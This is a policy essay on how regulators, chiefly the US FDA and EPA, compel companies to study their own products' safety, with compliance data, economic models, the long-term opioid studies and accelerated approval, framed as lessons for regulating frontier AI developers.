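# Compelling Companies to Do Safety Research: The Record, and What It Means for Frontier AI

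## What it means to order a company to study its own product

A study order legally requires a company to carry out a specified study of its own product at its own cost. Governments use these orders when a product is on the market or about to reach it, and nobody knows enough about a danger it may pose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders drug makers to run trials of medicines it has already approved, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) orders chemical firms to test substances for toxicity. The broader term "research mandate" covers any rule that requires companies to do safety research, including spending quotas and conditions of sale. Governments could also use study orders for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of the research into those models requires access that only the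 developers have.

A proper order includes an open question, a method, a deadline and someone outside the company to read the results. The U.S. Code's chapter on chemical testing is a fair template. Every testing requirement under it must identify the substance, set out the protocols and, for chemicals already in use, set a deadline for the company to submit results.

### Reports, fixed tests and management plans

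Companies owe regulators many other safety duties, and it is easy to count these as research when they are something else.

A reporting duty covers facts the company already has, so a company that has never looked for harms has none to report. For example, drug makers must send FDA a written report when a patient in a trial suffers harm that is "both serious and unexpected" (Polinsky and Shavell, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010). US drug law treats the duty to conduct studies separately. According to FDA's guidance *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), the agency may order a study only after finding that reports of side effects, together with its monitoring system, will not be enough to assess the risk. To order a clinical trial, in which investigators decide who gets the drug, it must also find that a lesser study, such as an analysis of insurance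 claims, would not be enough.

Fixed tests produce new data, but only the data a regulator decided in advance to require for every product of that kind. US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider. Polinsky and Shavell point out that makers need not test for a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must run a 30-minute flame test but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A maker can therefore comply in full and still miss a danger specific to one model.

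Other duties require a company to maintain a process, such as training, warnings, restricted distribution or internal review. For drugs, FDA imposes these duties through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which is legally separate from a required study under the agency's guidance. The distinction can be narrow, as it is for patient registries. A registry that enrolls patients so that they take a dangerous drug safely belongs to the mitigation strategy and has no completion date, but FDA can require a registry as a study if its purpose is to collect data for a study with a protocol and a final report. AI laws raise the same issue, because a developer can publish a safety framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them, without having to answer any particular question about its models.

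### Four legal forms

Regulators have the most leverage over a company before it is allowed to sell its product. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) described drug companies as eager to meet almost any FDA demand while an application was pending, because delay costs them sales. After approval, FDA's main threat was to withdraw the drug, which "can ring hollow" when patients depend on the drug. A federal panel recommended in 1977 that FDA gain the power to require further research as a condition of approval, but Congress did not grant a general power of this kind until 2007.

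A study that the law requires a drug's sponsor (the company holding the approval) to do is now called a postmarketing requirement, or PMR. A study that the sponsor only agrees to in writing is a postmarketing commitment, or PMC. For a PMR, FDA describes the study, including which patients it should cover. The sponsor discusses the design, drafts the protocol, proposes a timetable, and runs and pays for the study. FDA can also impose a PMR after approval if new safety information appears, so a PMR is not always a condition of approval.

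For some new chemicals, EPA has tied testing requirements to production volume. In one consent order, EPA (2016) let a company begin production but required two tiers of toxicity tests, each due at least 14 weeks before output reached a set volume. A company under such an order can delay testing only by limiting production.

Free-standing orders can cover products that need no new approval. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA can require tests of a chemical already in commerce if it finds that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, that existing information is insufficient, and that testing is necessary. EPA therefore needs some evidence of risk before it can demand more. The U.S. Code also lets EPA require tests without a finding of risk for chemicals with substantial production and release or human exposure, but EPA must then write a full regulation instead of issuing an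 order. EPA can also order data that it needs for a formal risk evaluation. It did this for nine chemicals in January 2021, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, and sought more data on eight of them in March 2022. The agency calls drafting these orders "complex and resource-intensive", which counts against treating them as a light-touch tool.

A negotiated consent agreement has the same legal force with less conflict. EPA enters one only if the agency, the companies and other interested parties agree on the testing. EPA limits the talks to six months unless it extends them, and can impose a compulsory test rule if they fail. One example covers D4, a silicone ingredient that persists in sediment and builds up in aquatic animals. In EPA's *Enforceable Consent Agreement for Environmental Testing for Octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane (D4)* (2014), five manufacturers agreed to measure the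 chemical in wastewater, rivers, sediment and fish around 14 sites. The companies drafted the study plan, and EPA had to approve it before fieldwork began. The agreement called for a single commercial laboratory where possible, gave EPA the right to inspect, and made any breach a violation of the Act. EPA estimated the total cost at $1.0 to $1.2 million, split among the five manufacturers.

The last form is a settlement after a violation. A regulator accuses a company of breaking the law, and the company agrees to a study as one condition of closing the case. The airbag maker Takata agreed to an order of this kind with the US road-safety regulator in 2015. In these settlements the company is in a weak bargaining position, but the study starts after the harm has come to light.

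| Form | Who designs the study | Who conducts it | Who pays | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of approval (US drugs) | FDA describes it; the sponsor drafts the protocol and FDA comments | The sponsor | The sponsor | FDA; the public can see its status |
| Free-standing order (US chemicals) | EPA sets protocols and deadline | The companies, or one firm or outside party on their behalf | The companies, who also owe EPA a fee | EPA and the public, minus confidential business information |
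| Negotiated consent agreement (US chemicals) | The companies draft a plan; EPA approves it | The companies, often through a laboratory | The companies, who now also owe EPA a fee | EPA and the public, with the same exception |
| Settlement after a violation | The company and the regulator bargain over it | The company or outside experts, as the terms provide | The company | The regulator, and sometimes a court or monitor |

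In nearly every cell of the middle columns, the company does the study and pays for it. This spares taxpayers the cost and uses the people who know the product best, but it also puts the party with the most to lose from a bad result in charge of the study.

### Why companies study too little unprompted

A numerical example shows how much a company has to lose. Suppose a product will earn its maker 200 (all figures in millions). There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden defect, which would cost other people 1,000. The company would pay only 100 of that, perhaps because most victims cannot prove what hurt them. A test costs 5 and always finds the defect, and a bad result ends sales.

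If the firm skips the test, it expects to earn 200 minus a 10% chance of paying 100, which is 190. If it tests, it has a 90% chance of earning 200 and pays 5 for the test, for an expected 175. Testing would leave the firm 15 worse off, so it skips the test. For society, taking the firm's earnings as the product's whole benefit, the untested product is worth 200 minus a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which is 100. The tested product is worth 175, so testing would make society 75 better off.

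Only 5 of that 15 is the price of the test. The other 10 is the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of giving up the 100 in profit that the firm would still have made by selling a defective product. Paying for the test with public funds would therefore not change the firm's decision.

Making the firm pay for more of the harm would give it a reason to study its product. If it pays a quarter of the damage, it is indifferent between studying and not studying. If it pays for all of it, its costs and benefits match society's. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) proves a general version of this result. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the firm gathers the socially optimal amount of information. Liability for carelessness alone may or may not have this effect, depending on how courts define carelessness. *Liability,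 Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle 2014) shows that even strict liability may fail to make firms investigate once they can buy insurance. Insurance covers an uninformed firm against discovering that it belongs in the dangerous class, which makes it cheaper to stay uninformed.

A study order instead penalizes a company for not testing. The default consequence is what happens to the company or product if the study never arrives. In the example, it has to cost the firm more than 15, after allowing for the chance that the regulator never acts. FDA's fines for neglecting a required study start at up to $250,000 per violation and can reach $10 million in a single proceeding, so the firm in the example would rather pay the maximum fine than test. FDA can also bar the drug from sale, which would cost the firm far more than 15, but that threat works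 only if companies believe the agency would take a useful drug away from patients.

### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

Requiring companies to publish what they know looks cheaper than requiring them to do research, but it lets them avoid publishing bad news by never learning it. Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, observed that firms have more reason to investigate when they may keep the results private. Polinsky and Shavell later applied this point to product risks.

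In this model, each firm sells one product of unknown harmfulness and can pay to learn how harmful it is. Buyers bear the harm and pay less for a product they think is riskier. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers know this, but they cannot distinguish a firm that is hiding bad results from one that never tested, so a firm can benefit from hiding them. If disclosure is compulsory, buyers infer that a silent firm did not test, and they assume its product is of average harmfulness.

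A numerical example based on the paper's case of a straight-line demand curve shows the effect. Suppose harm is equally likely to be low or high. A firm earns 16 if buyers know the harm is low, 1 if they know it is high, and 6.25 if they assume the average. If firms must publish their results, a firm earns 8.5 on average by testing and 6.25 by not testing, so the test is worth 2.25. Now suppose firms may keep quiet and half of them test. Buyers suspect that a silent firm may be hiding bad news, so it earns only 4. A firm that tests earns 16 if the news is good and 4 if it conceals bad news, for an average of 10. A firm that doesn't test earns 4, so the test is now worth 6. If the test costs 4, the firm will run it only when disclosure is voluntary.

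Less testing need not mean a worse outcome, because under a duty to disclose, buyers also learn about bad results. However, more good results reach them when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either effect can be larger, but they found no simple rule for when each one is. They expect firms to test too little under compulsory disclosure because a firm captures only part of what buyers gain from better information (exactly half if demand is linear). In Shavell's earlier model, by contrast, voluntary disclosure gives too strong an incentive to investigate, and sellers should have to disclose. A later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020), finds that compulsory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners already know more than buyers before investigating, which seems true of most manufacturers.

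The result depends on fairly specific assumptions. It requires that buyers draw correct conclusions from a firm's silence, that firms can prove their results to buyers, and that the state can discover, at least some of the time, what a firm knows. It also requires that no regulator mandates testing, that the harm falls on buyers, and that the firm is either free of liability or liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability the effect disappears, because buyers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk. When the harm falls on bystanders, as with a pollutant, buyers have less reason to punish either silence or bad news, so it would have to be fear of regulators and courts that deters a firm from testing. The result is also theoretical. It shows that a disclosure duty can discourage testing, but not how often it has.

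Polinsky and Shavell's argument does support requiring firms both to study their products and to disclose what they find. If a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, they write, it should also mandate disclosure, since disclosure could no longer discourage firms from investigating. They doubt that regulators know enough to exercise such control, and cite bicycle brakes and mattresses as examples.

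### Finished, sound, gamed, used

Whether regulators know enough is partly an empirical matter, and there are decades of study orders to examine. Four questions apply to each.

Determining whether a study was finished often takes more than simple counting. EPA's *Final Enforceable Consent Agreement and Testing Consent Order for Octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane (D4)* (2014) took effect on April 4, 2014, and allowed 810 days for the work, which put the deadline in June 2016. According to EPA, the companies completed the requirements in September 2017, about 15 months after that deadline. The agreement allowed for schedule changes, so the delay was not necessarily a breach. FDA measures lateness against the original schedule even when a sponsor has good reasons for the delay.

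A study is sound if it could have found the danger had the danger been there. FDA's guidance calls for observational studies to have a protocol, hypotheses fixed in advance and normally a control group, and for trials to be large enough to detect the risk in question. If the test in the earlier example caught only half of all defects, society would expect 135 from the tested product instead of 175, even though the company had completed the study.

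A company ordered to test its product has a reason to game the study by choosing the wrong dose, population or site, because it would expect 185 from a test that finds nothing and 175 from an honest one. The wording of the test requirements affects how much room it has to do this. Under the D4 agreement, the companies had to follow every test provision worded with "shall" but could depart without penalty from any worded with "should". Gaming is also the hardest of the four to establish, because honest scientists run weak studies too. Proving it usually takes internal documents or an independent study that got a different answer, so a lack of proof is only mildly reassuring.

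It matters whether anyone uses the results of an ordered study. In the example, the whole social gain comes from stopping sales of the defective product. If the test finds the defect and nobody acts, the expected value to society is 95, compared with 100 without the test. EPA wrote that it would use the D4 data, along with other information, to assess exposures and risks, but that only describes an intention. A reassuring result may rightly change nothing, so the sign that a study was used is a decision, such as a new warning label, a recall or a renewed approval, that would have gone differently had the study come out the other way.

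## Safety studies ordered after a drug is on the US market

The National Academies point out that drug companies usually win approval with data on a few hundred or a few thousand people, followed for a fairly short time. Trials of that size miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a company that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. Trials also miss harms that take years to develop, and early trials typically leave out the elderly. Drugs therefore need further study once they are on sale, and FDA has mostly relied on the companies that sell them to do it.

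### From L-dopa to the 2007 Act

In 1970, FDA approved levodopa (L-dopa) for Parkinson's disease on condition that the manufacturer agree to do more studies afterward. This was the agency's first request for such research. According to Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later*, the drug restored movement to patients whose doctors had had little to offer beyond rest and dietary supplements. Patients would probably take it for decades, but nobody had studied long-term use, and the manufacturer had not finished its toxicity tests in animals.

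Agreements like this remained the norm for decades. Companies had agreed to do about 90% of postmarketing studies between 1990 and 2004, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. FDA could compel a study only if it had approved the drug for adults without data on children, approved it early on indirect evidence of benefit, or approved it on animal data because human trials would have been unethical. It could not compel one just because it suspected a new side effect.

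FDA also kept poor track of what companies had promised. In 2006 the inspector general of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), found that nearly a third of companies' annual progress reports were missing or incomplete. This weakness was old. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, a history of mostly failed attempts to regulate popular psychiatric drugs from the 1940s through the 1980s, identifies FDA's control of drugs after approval as the "pocket of weakness" in its title.

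FDA approved Pfizer's painkiller Lyrica in 2004 on condition that Pfizer study its effect on vision, because some patients had reported blurred sight. The study was due in 2009, but nearly ten years later Undark found it still marked as delayed in FDA's database. Pfizer had spent more than $33 million on television advertisements for Lyrica in September 2017 alone.

Congress granted the general power in 2007 through the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which added section 505(o)(3) to the main US drug statute, effective March 2008. The section lets FDA require a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when existing data suggest there might be one. A risk is serious if it involves, for example, death, hospitalization, lasting disability or a birth defect. In 2018 Congress passed an opioid law, the SUPPORT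 Act, that also lets FDA order a trial of whether a drug loses its effect over time.

FDA quickly began using the new power. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016) counted 1,256 requirements between fiscal years 2008 and 2014, 657 of them under section 505(o)(3). Only 28% of the required studies whose type was known were clinical trials. The rest included observational studies, pharmacology studies and registries of people taking the drug.

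### How an order proceeds

FDA usually starts preparing an order while it is still reviewing the drug. The reviewers send the company a list of studies they are considering, with brief reasons, and ask it to propose dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. FDA checks whether the dates are realistic and writes them into the approval letter, or into a separate letter if it orders the study later. The company can appeal within the agency.

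The next step is the protocol, which FDA treats as final only after its reviewers have commented and the company has revised it. This gives the agency a chance to fix a weak design before any patient enrolls, but it can take a long time. FDA told the inspector general that disagreement over design was one reason for delay.

Every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of the drug's approval, the company must report on the study's progress. For a clinical trial under section 505(o)(3), it must state whether enrollment has begun, how many people have enrolled, when it expects to finish and what difficulties it has met. FDA then labels the study "pending" if it has not begun and is not yet due to begin, "ongoing" if it is on schedule, "delayed" if it is behind schedule, and "terminated" if the company stopped it early without sending a final report. FDA judges progress against the original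 schedule, except for pediatric studies whose deadline it has extended.

When the final report arrives, the status changes to "submitted". FDA reviews the report and, if satisfied, tells the company in writing that it has fulfilled the requirement. FDA can instead release the company from the requirement if the study has become impossible or would no longer be informative, or if the company has withdrawn the drug. FDA closed 237 requirements in fiscal 2024, according to its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. Companies had fulfilled 156 of them. FDA released 19 others and issued revised ones in their place, and it dropped the remaining 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had been withdrawn.

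A company that misses a date under section 505(o)(3) breaks the law unless it shows "good cause", which FDA has the discretion to define. The agency had published no guidance on what the phrase meant as of March 2016, but did so in July 2023.

All of this depends on FDA knowing where each study stands, and in 2016 it often did not. Its tracking system could not alert staff to an overdue annual report. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 46 of 239 annual reports lacked the number identifying the requirement, and that FDA had not updated the status of 63 of 825 open requirements for two years or more. Of the 750 annual reports due in fiscal 2024 from companies with open requirements or commitments, 66 still arrived late and 101 did not arrive during the year. When a report is missing, FDA uses the latest information it has, so some of its published statuses are probably out of date.

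### Why the counts conflict

Published estimates of companies' compliance rates range from about a third to nearly nine in ten. Most of the difference comes from which studies each author counted.

The best-known dispute dates from 2017, when Steven Woloshin and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that followed 614 requirements and commitments FDA had set in 2009 and 2010. Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* that after five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started. FDA officials replied that 88% of requirements were on schedule in 2015.

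Both figures can be right, because a study due in 2030 can be on schedule for years without producing a result. The officials also objected that Woloshin and colleagues had mixed requirements with commitments and made no allowance for justified delays. They also said the "not started" group included terminated and released studies, some of which may have begun.

FDA's later figures cover 783 requirements and commitments from fiscal 2018 and 2019, as they stood in September 2024. Companies had completed 51% of them, counting a study as completed if the company had at least submitted a final report. Another 28% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% were pending, terminated or released. Woloshin and colleagues found nearly the same split for studies set almost a decade earlier. The completion rate for requirements alone is 44%, so separating them from commitments, as the officials wanted, makes the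 record look worse.

FDA reported that 70% of 1,636 open requirements were on schedule in fiscal 2024. Eglovitch (2026), in the trade press article *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, took this to mean that most manufacturers had met their requirements. But 616 of the 1,636 studies were pending, meaning their start dates had not yet arrived, so they had had little chance to be late. Without them, 52% (531 of 1,020) were on schedule. The same calculation gives 60% for safety studies under section 505(o)(3).

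In one respect, the 52% figure makes companies' record look worse than it is. A study leaves the open pool once the company finishes it and FDA accepts it, while a late study stays in, so late studies accumulate. This also makes it hard to infer a trend from the headline figure, which was 81% in fiscal 2017 according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Statement by FDA Commissioner on Industry Accountability for Post-Marketing Studies*. FDA warns against such comparisons. Following all the studies set in a single year is more informative, and this table does so for fiscal 2018.

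| Status on September 30, 2024 | Requirements set in fiscal 2018 (316) | Commitments set in fiscal 2018 (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Final report submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Pending or ongoing | 46 (15%) | 2 (2%) |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Released | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |

Companies fulfilled the commitments, which no statute obliged them to make, about twice as often as the requirements. This gap may reflect differences between the studies rather than an advantage of asking over ordering. Companies can decline to commit to a study they expect to be difficult, and FDA needs its legal power most for those studies. The agency's examples of requirements include a trial measuring heart attacks and a study of safety in pregnancy, while its examples of commitments include estimating how often a medical problem occurs in people who don't take the drug.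 Requirements also include pediatric studies, which make up just over half of the open requirements that are behind schedule. FDA's tables don't separate these explanations, so the effect of legal force remains unknown.

The 20% that FDA released are also hard to interpret, because a release may be sensible or may excuse a company from a study it made no effort to carry out. Of the 140 releases in the inspector general's sample, FDA granted 55 because the study was not feasible, 49 because another study had superseded it, 27 because it was no longer needed and 9 because the drug was not on the market. Woloshin and colleagues asked FDA to publish its reasons for each release, which would let outsiders judge whether the 55 releases for infeasibility were justified.

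The lowest and highest published rates both come from unusual samples. Undark looked up 103 studies from 2011 and 2012 in FDA's public database. All were due by January 2018, and 37 were marked as fulfilled. FDA now removes studies from the database a year after closing them. If it also did so in 2018, the search would have missed most of the studies that companies had finished on time.

At the other end of the range, Maximilian Siebert and colleagues found in July 2026 that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials, or 86%. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, the team started with 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023 and found that 59 (16%) had a relevant requirement or commitment. By comparison, about 80% of the novel drugs that FDA approved in 2015 came with postmarketing studies, and the average was about seven per drug. Part of the difference is that Siebert and colleagues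 counted only trials of safety or efficacy. But even if 28% of the studies were trials, 370 drugs should have had several hundred trials.

Their trials also finished remarkably fast. To count as complete, a trial had to end by December 2023, when some of the drugs had been on sale for less than a year. By September 2024, companies had submitted or fulfilled only a third of all the requirements that FDA set from fiscal 2018 through 2023. The 88 were probably trials that had already come due or were easy to trace in public records. If so, the 86% figure fairly describes those trials but not everything FDA ordered.

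The figures by year are the best available on whether companies finish these studies. They suggest that companies deliver somewhat under half of required studies within five to seven years, never do about a fifth in their original form, and are late with most of the rest.

### What the finished studies changed

When companies do finish these studies, the results often lead to changes. The HHS Office of Inspector General examined all 108 requirements that companies fulfilled in fiscal 2014, excluding those for biological products. In 58 cases (54%), FDA asked the company to act on the findings. It asked for 32 changes to safety information on labels and 27 to efficacy information. It also issued one new requirement and modified one risk-management program.

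This is fairly strong evidence that FDA used the studies. Some of the other 50 studies may also have been useful because they showed that a suspected danger was not real. However, the count covers a single year and treats a minor correction the same as a warning about a fatal side effect. None of the 61 actions was a drug withdrawal. Pediatric studies made up 43% of all requirements in the period, so many of the efficacy changes may simply have added information about children.

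If about half of finished studies change a label, a late study often leaves doctors relying on an incomplete label, and they may not know it. Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Undark that labels don't have to disclose that a required study is unfinished.

Doctors and outside researchers also need to see the results. US law requires companies to post the results of certain clinical trials on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. By the end of 2025, at least two years after the trials ended, Siebert and colleagues could find published results for 67 of the 76 completed trials in their study, but only 58 had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Al-Faruque reported that companies had published 94% of the efficacy trials but 75% of the safety trials. This could be because companies are slower to publicize bad news, or because journals are less interested in safety studies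 that find nothing. The registry requirement doesn't apply to the nearly three-quarters of required studies that aren't trials.

### Letters but no fines

FDA has mostly enforced these orders by writing letters. For requirements set between fiscal years 2008 and 2014, the HHS Office of Inspector General counted 32 letters and memos about noncompliance, 22 of them about pediatric studies. Only one was a warning letter, the formal step before a penalty. FDA sent it in February 2012, after almost two years of sending the same company advice letters, emails and other notices.

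That company was almost certainly Merck. Mezher's search found only one warning letter on the subject between 2012 and 2017, and it concerned an overdue study of pancreas inflammation for Merck's diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. In response, Merck sent FDA a new protocol and delivered results in December 2012 and February 2013. Another company, Shionogi, received a milder letter about its painkiller Rybix, decided that the study would cost too much, and took the drug off the market. In 2018 FDA sent a warning letter to Perrigo over a testosterone gel.

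FDA told Mezher in September 2017 that it had never fined a company for neglecting a postmarketing requirement. About a year later David Clissold, a Washington attorney who advises drug companies, told Undark that the agency had never fined a company or forced a drug off the market for this reason. FDA's fiscal 2024 report mentions its enforcement powers but no case in which it used them, though the report counts studies and is not a record of penalties. For at least the first decade of the law, a company that ignored an order could expect letters and some bad publicity. Merck's response suggests that these can be enough to get a large firm with a valuable drug to do a study it can afford. They are less likely to move a company that could lose a great deal from the results.

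Herder (2019), in *Pharmaceutical Drugs of Uncertain Value*, asked 23 current and former FDA leaders why the agency holds back. He concluded that it lacks staff, internal coordination and adequate legal powers, and that withdrawing an approved use is politically difficult when companies and patients both object. The officials were well aware of these problems but seemed resigned to them. People who run an agency have reasons to blame its budget and legal powers, so such interviews are weak evidence that more money or power would change much. Patients' objections are harder to discount, because they would make withdrawal difficult even for a well-funded regulator.

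Others put more weight on the agency's culture. Ken Kaitin, who directed a drug development research center at Tufts University, told Undark that FDA had come to see itself as a partner of industry and was uncomfortable policing it. He also suspected that the agency doubted the value of some of the studies it ordered. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* traces the closer relationship to a series of laws since 1992, under which companies pay fees to FDA and the agency commits to goals such as faster reviews.

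### What companies study without an order

A weakly enforced order could still be worth having if companies would otherwise do nothing. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) examined drugs that FDA had approved without requiring or requesting further clinical studies. Companies rarely ran new trials of these drugs for the use FDA had first approved, according to *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019).

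Companies also have a commercial reason to favor trials in new diseases, which may open new markets, over trials in the approved use, which put existing sales at risk. The comparison is imperfect, though, because FDA presumably left these drugs without an order when it saw fewer open questions about them, so companies may have had less to study.

### The long-term opioid studies

Opioid painkillers were the hardest test of FDA's power to order studies. US pharmacies dispensed about 112 million opioid prescriptions in 1992 and 263 million in 2012, and overdose deaths rose over the same period. Many patients took the drugs for months or years to treat chronic pain. Yet when FDA reviewed the research, it concluded that doctors needed better estimates of how many long-term patients became addicted or overdosed, and of which patients were most at risk.

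In September 2013, FDA ordered the makers of extended-release and long-acting opioids to study the drugs' safety. FDA (2025) described the order and what followed in a briefing document for its outside advisers. The order set four requirements for observational research, which records what happens to patients in ordinary care, and one for a clinical trial to measure hyperalgesia, a condition in which opioids make people more sensitive to pain. The companies formed a consortium to do the work jointly, and FDA held a public meeting on the designs in May 2014.

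While the companies were drafting protocols, it became clear that the questions needed more separate studies. In February 2016 FDA released the companies from all five requirements and issued eleven new ones. Eight of these were only for developing and checking measuring tools, such as a questionnaire on misuse and a method of spotting overdoses in medical records. Four of the eight produced tools that were too inaccurate to use. Replacing the requirements also affected how the delay would look in FDA's statistics. FDA judges a study by its original timetable, but this rule offers less protection when the agency can replace the requirement, and with it the timetable. The two main studies grew out of orders from 2013, but their deadline was now March 2020.

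The companies missed that deadline too. In 2017 the consortium told FDA that at the current pace it would not finish recruiting patients for one of the main studies until 2028. Doctors were starting fewer patients on long-acting opioids, and more of those patients than expected were terminally ill, which made them ineligible. FDA extended the deadline by a year, added a study site and a second group of patients, and relaxed the entry rules. After further delays during the COVID-19 pandemic, the companies submitted the final reports in January 2023. They had completed the other main study in June 2021.

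The slower study followed people starting long-term opioid treatment and interviewed them over 12 months. It analyzed 978 patients taking long-acting opioids and 1,244 in a broader group of long-term users, according to FDA (2025), which announced the results. About 22% began to misuse their medicine, meaning they took it for a medical purpose but not as directed. About 9% began to take it for its psychological or physical effects, which the study classed as abuse.

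The measured rate of addiction depended heavily on how addiction was defined. Under the standard psychiatric criteria, 5.8% of the long-acting group developed moderate or severe opioid use disorder within the year. Under a "pain-adjusted" version, which counted most symptoms only when the patient gave a reason other than pain for taking the drug, the figure was 1.4%. The reason for adjusting is that a patient in severe pain may crave relief without being addicted. But Public Citizen's *Testimony regarding post-marking studies on long-term opioid use* (2025) warned that the lower estimates could miss real cases. There is no direct evidence that the companies chose a measure to flatter their results, although they did run the studies that validated the interview. FDA had reviewed the protocols and analysis plans in advance, and it published both figures.

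The other study used the records of about 220,000 patients who began long-term opioid use between 2006 and 2016. Over five years, about 1.5% of patients in two commercial insurance programs and one managed-care program had an overdose, compared with about 4% in a Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes. Roughly 17% of the first recorded overdoses were fatal. Patients on higher doses at the start were more likely to overdose.

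These estimates have serious weaknesses, most of which FDA itself listed. About 80% of patients dropped out of the records during follow-up, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The study excluded people with a recent overdose, who were probably at the highest risk, and it missed overdoses that a bystander reversed without medical help. Some of the overdoses it counted may have involved heroin or illegal fentanyl. Everyone in both main studies was taking opioids long term, so neither study could show how many similar patients would have come to harm without the drugs.

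FDA used the results, but how much they changed is debatable. In July 2025, after a meeting with its advisers, it required new labels for opioid painkillers that give the estimated rates of addiction, abuse, misuse and overdose and put more emphasis on the danger of higher doses. The rates were new, but the label's most prominent warning already covered the risks, and FDA had told its advisers that the strongest findings generally agreed with existing labels. Opioid prescribing had also fallen by then. Pharmacies dispensed 127 million opioid prescriptions in 2023, less than half the 2012 figure, and most opioid deaths now involved illegal fentanyl.

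One of the label changes came more from missing evidence than from the studies' findings. FDA removed the phrase "extended treatment period" from the description of approved uses to avoid implying that data supported indefinite use. The agency acknowledged "the absence of adequate and well-controlled studies on long-term opioid effectiveness", according to *FDA Requires Major Changes to Opioid Pain Medication Labeling to Emphasize Risks*.

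That evidence was supposed to come from the clinical trial. When FDA reissued the hyperalgesia requirement in 2016, it added an assessment of the drugs' risks relative to their efficacy. The companies' first attempt at the trial ended in 2018 because they could not recruit enough patients, according to Citeline's *Opioid Long-Term Effectiveness*. Recruiting is predictably difficult when a drug is already on sale, since patients can get it from their own doctors without the chance of being assigned to something else.

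In February 2019 FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said that the agency would use its new powers to order trials of opioids' long-term efficacy within "the next several months" (Pink Sheet, *Long-Term Opioid Efficacy Studies Will Take Years, Gottlieb Says*, 2019). He had in mind a design in which every patient first takes the drug and investigators then randomly switch some of them to a placebo. By March 2022 the companies had a draft protocol for a 12-month randomized trial of extended-release morphine. FDA gave the protocol to its advisers, and at a meeting in April 2023, Kilgore (2023), an FDA medical officer, presented the design questions that the advisers still had to discuss.

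When FDA announced the new labels in July 2025, it said a randomized trial would examine the risks of long-term opioid use relative to its efficacy. *FDA Requiring Stronger Safety Labels for Opioid Medications* described the trial as a new requirement and said the agency would closely monitor its progress, but the trial's purpose closely matches that of the one in the 2016 order. In May 2025, Public Citizen had told the advisers that there was still no data showing that long-term opioid use for non-cancer pain is reasonably safe and effective.

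## Confirmatory trials for drugs approved early

Accelerated approval gives FDA more power over a company than an ordinary safety order does. It lets the company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that the drug helps patients. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps as predicted. FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

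A company seeking ordinary approval has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. For accelerated approval it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a marker such as tumor size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Neither Congress nor FDA has said how likely that must be, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

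Two Alzheimer's drugs, Aduhelm and lecanemab, show how little a surrogate can establish about whether a drug helps patients. Both clear amyloid plaques from the brain. Aduhelm's two identically designed trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline, and FDA approved it in 2021 because it reduced plaques. Its maker stopped selling it in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early. FDA granted lecanemab, which the same company helped develop, accelerated approval based on the same surrogate in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit later that year.

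The pathway began in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, and it has helped many patients. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

### Why finishing gains the company so little

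Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of failing its confirmatory trial, which would end sales. Each year of delay is worth an expected $60 million to the company. If the drug works, the company gains only what full approval adds, such as wider insurance coverage, by finishing a year sooner. Full approval would have to raise the drug's earnings by more than a quarter for the company to profit from finishing sooner, even if the trial cost nothing.

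Even a company that wants to finish a confirmatory trial may struggle to recruit patients, as the opioid makers did, because patients can already get the drug. The inspector general raised the same problem in a 2022 report, summarized in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* (Craven, 2022).

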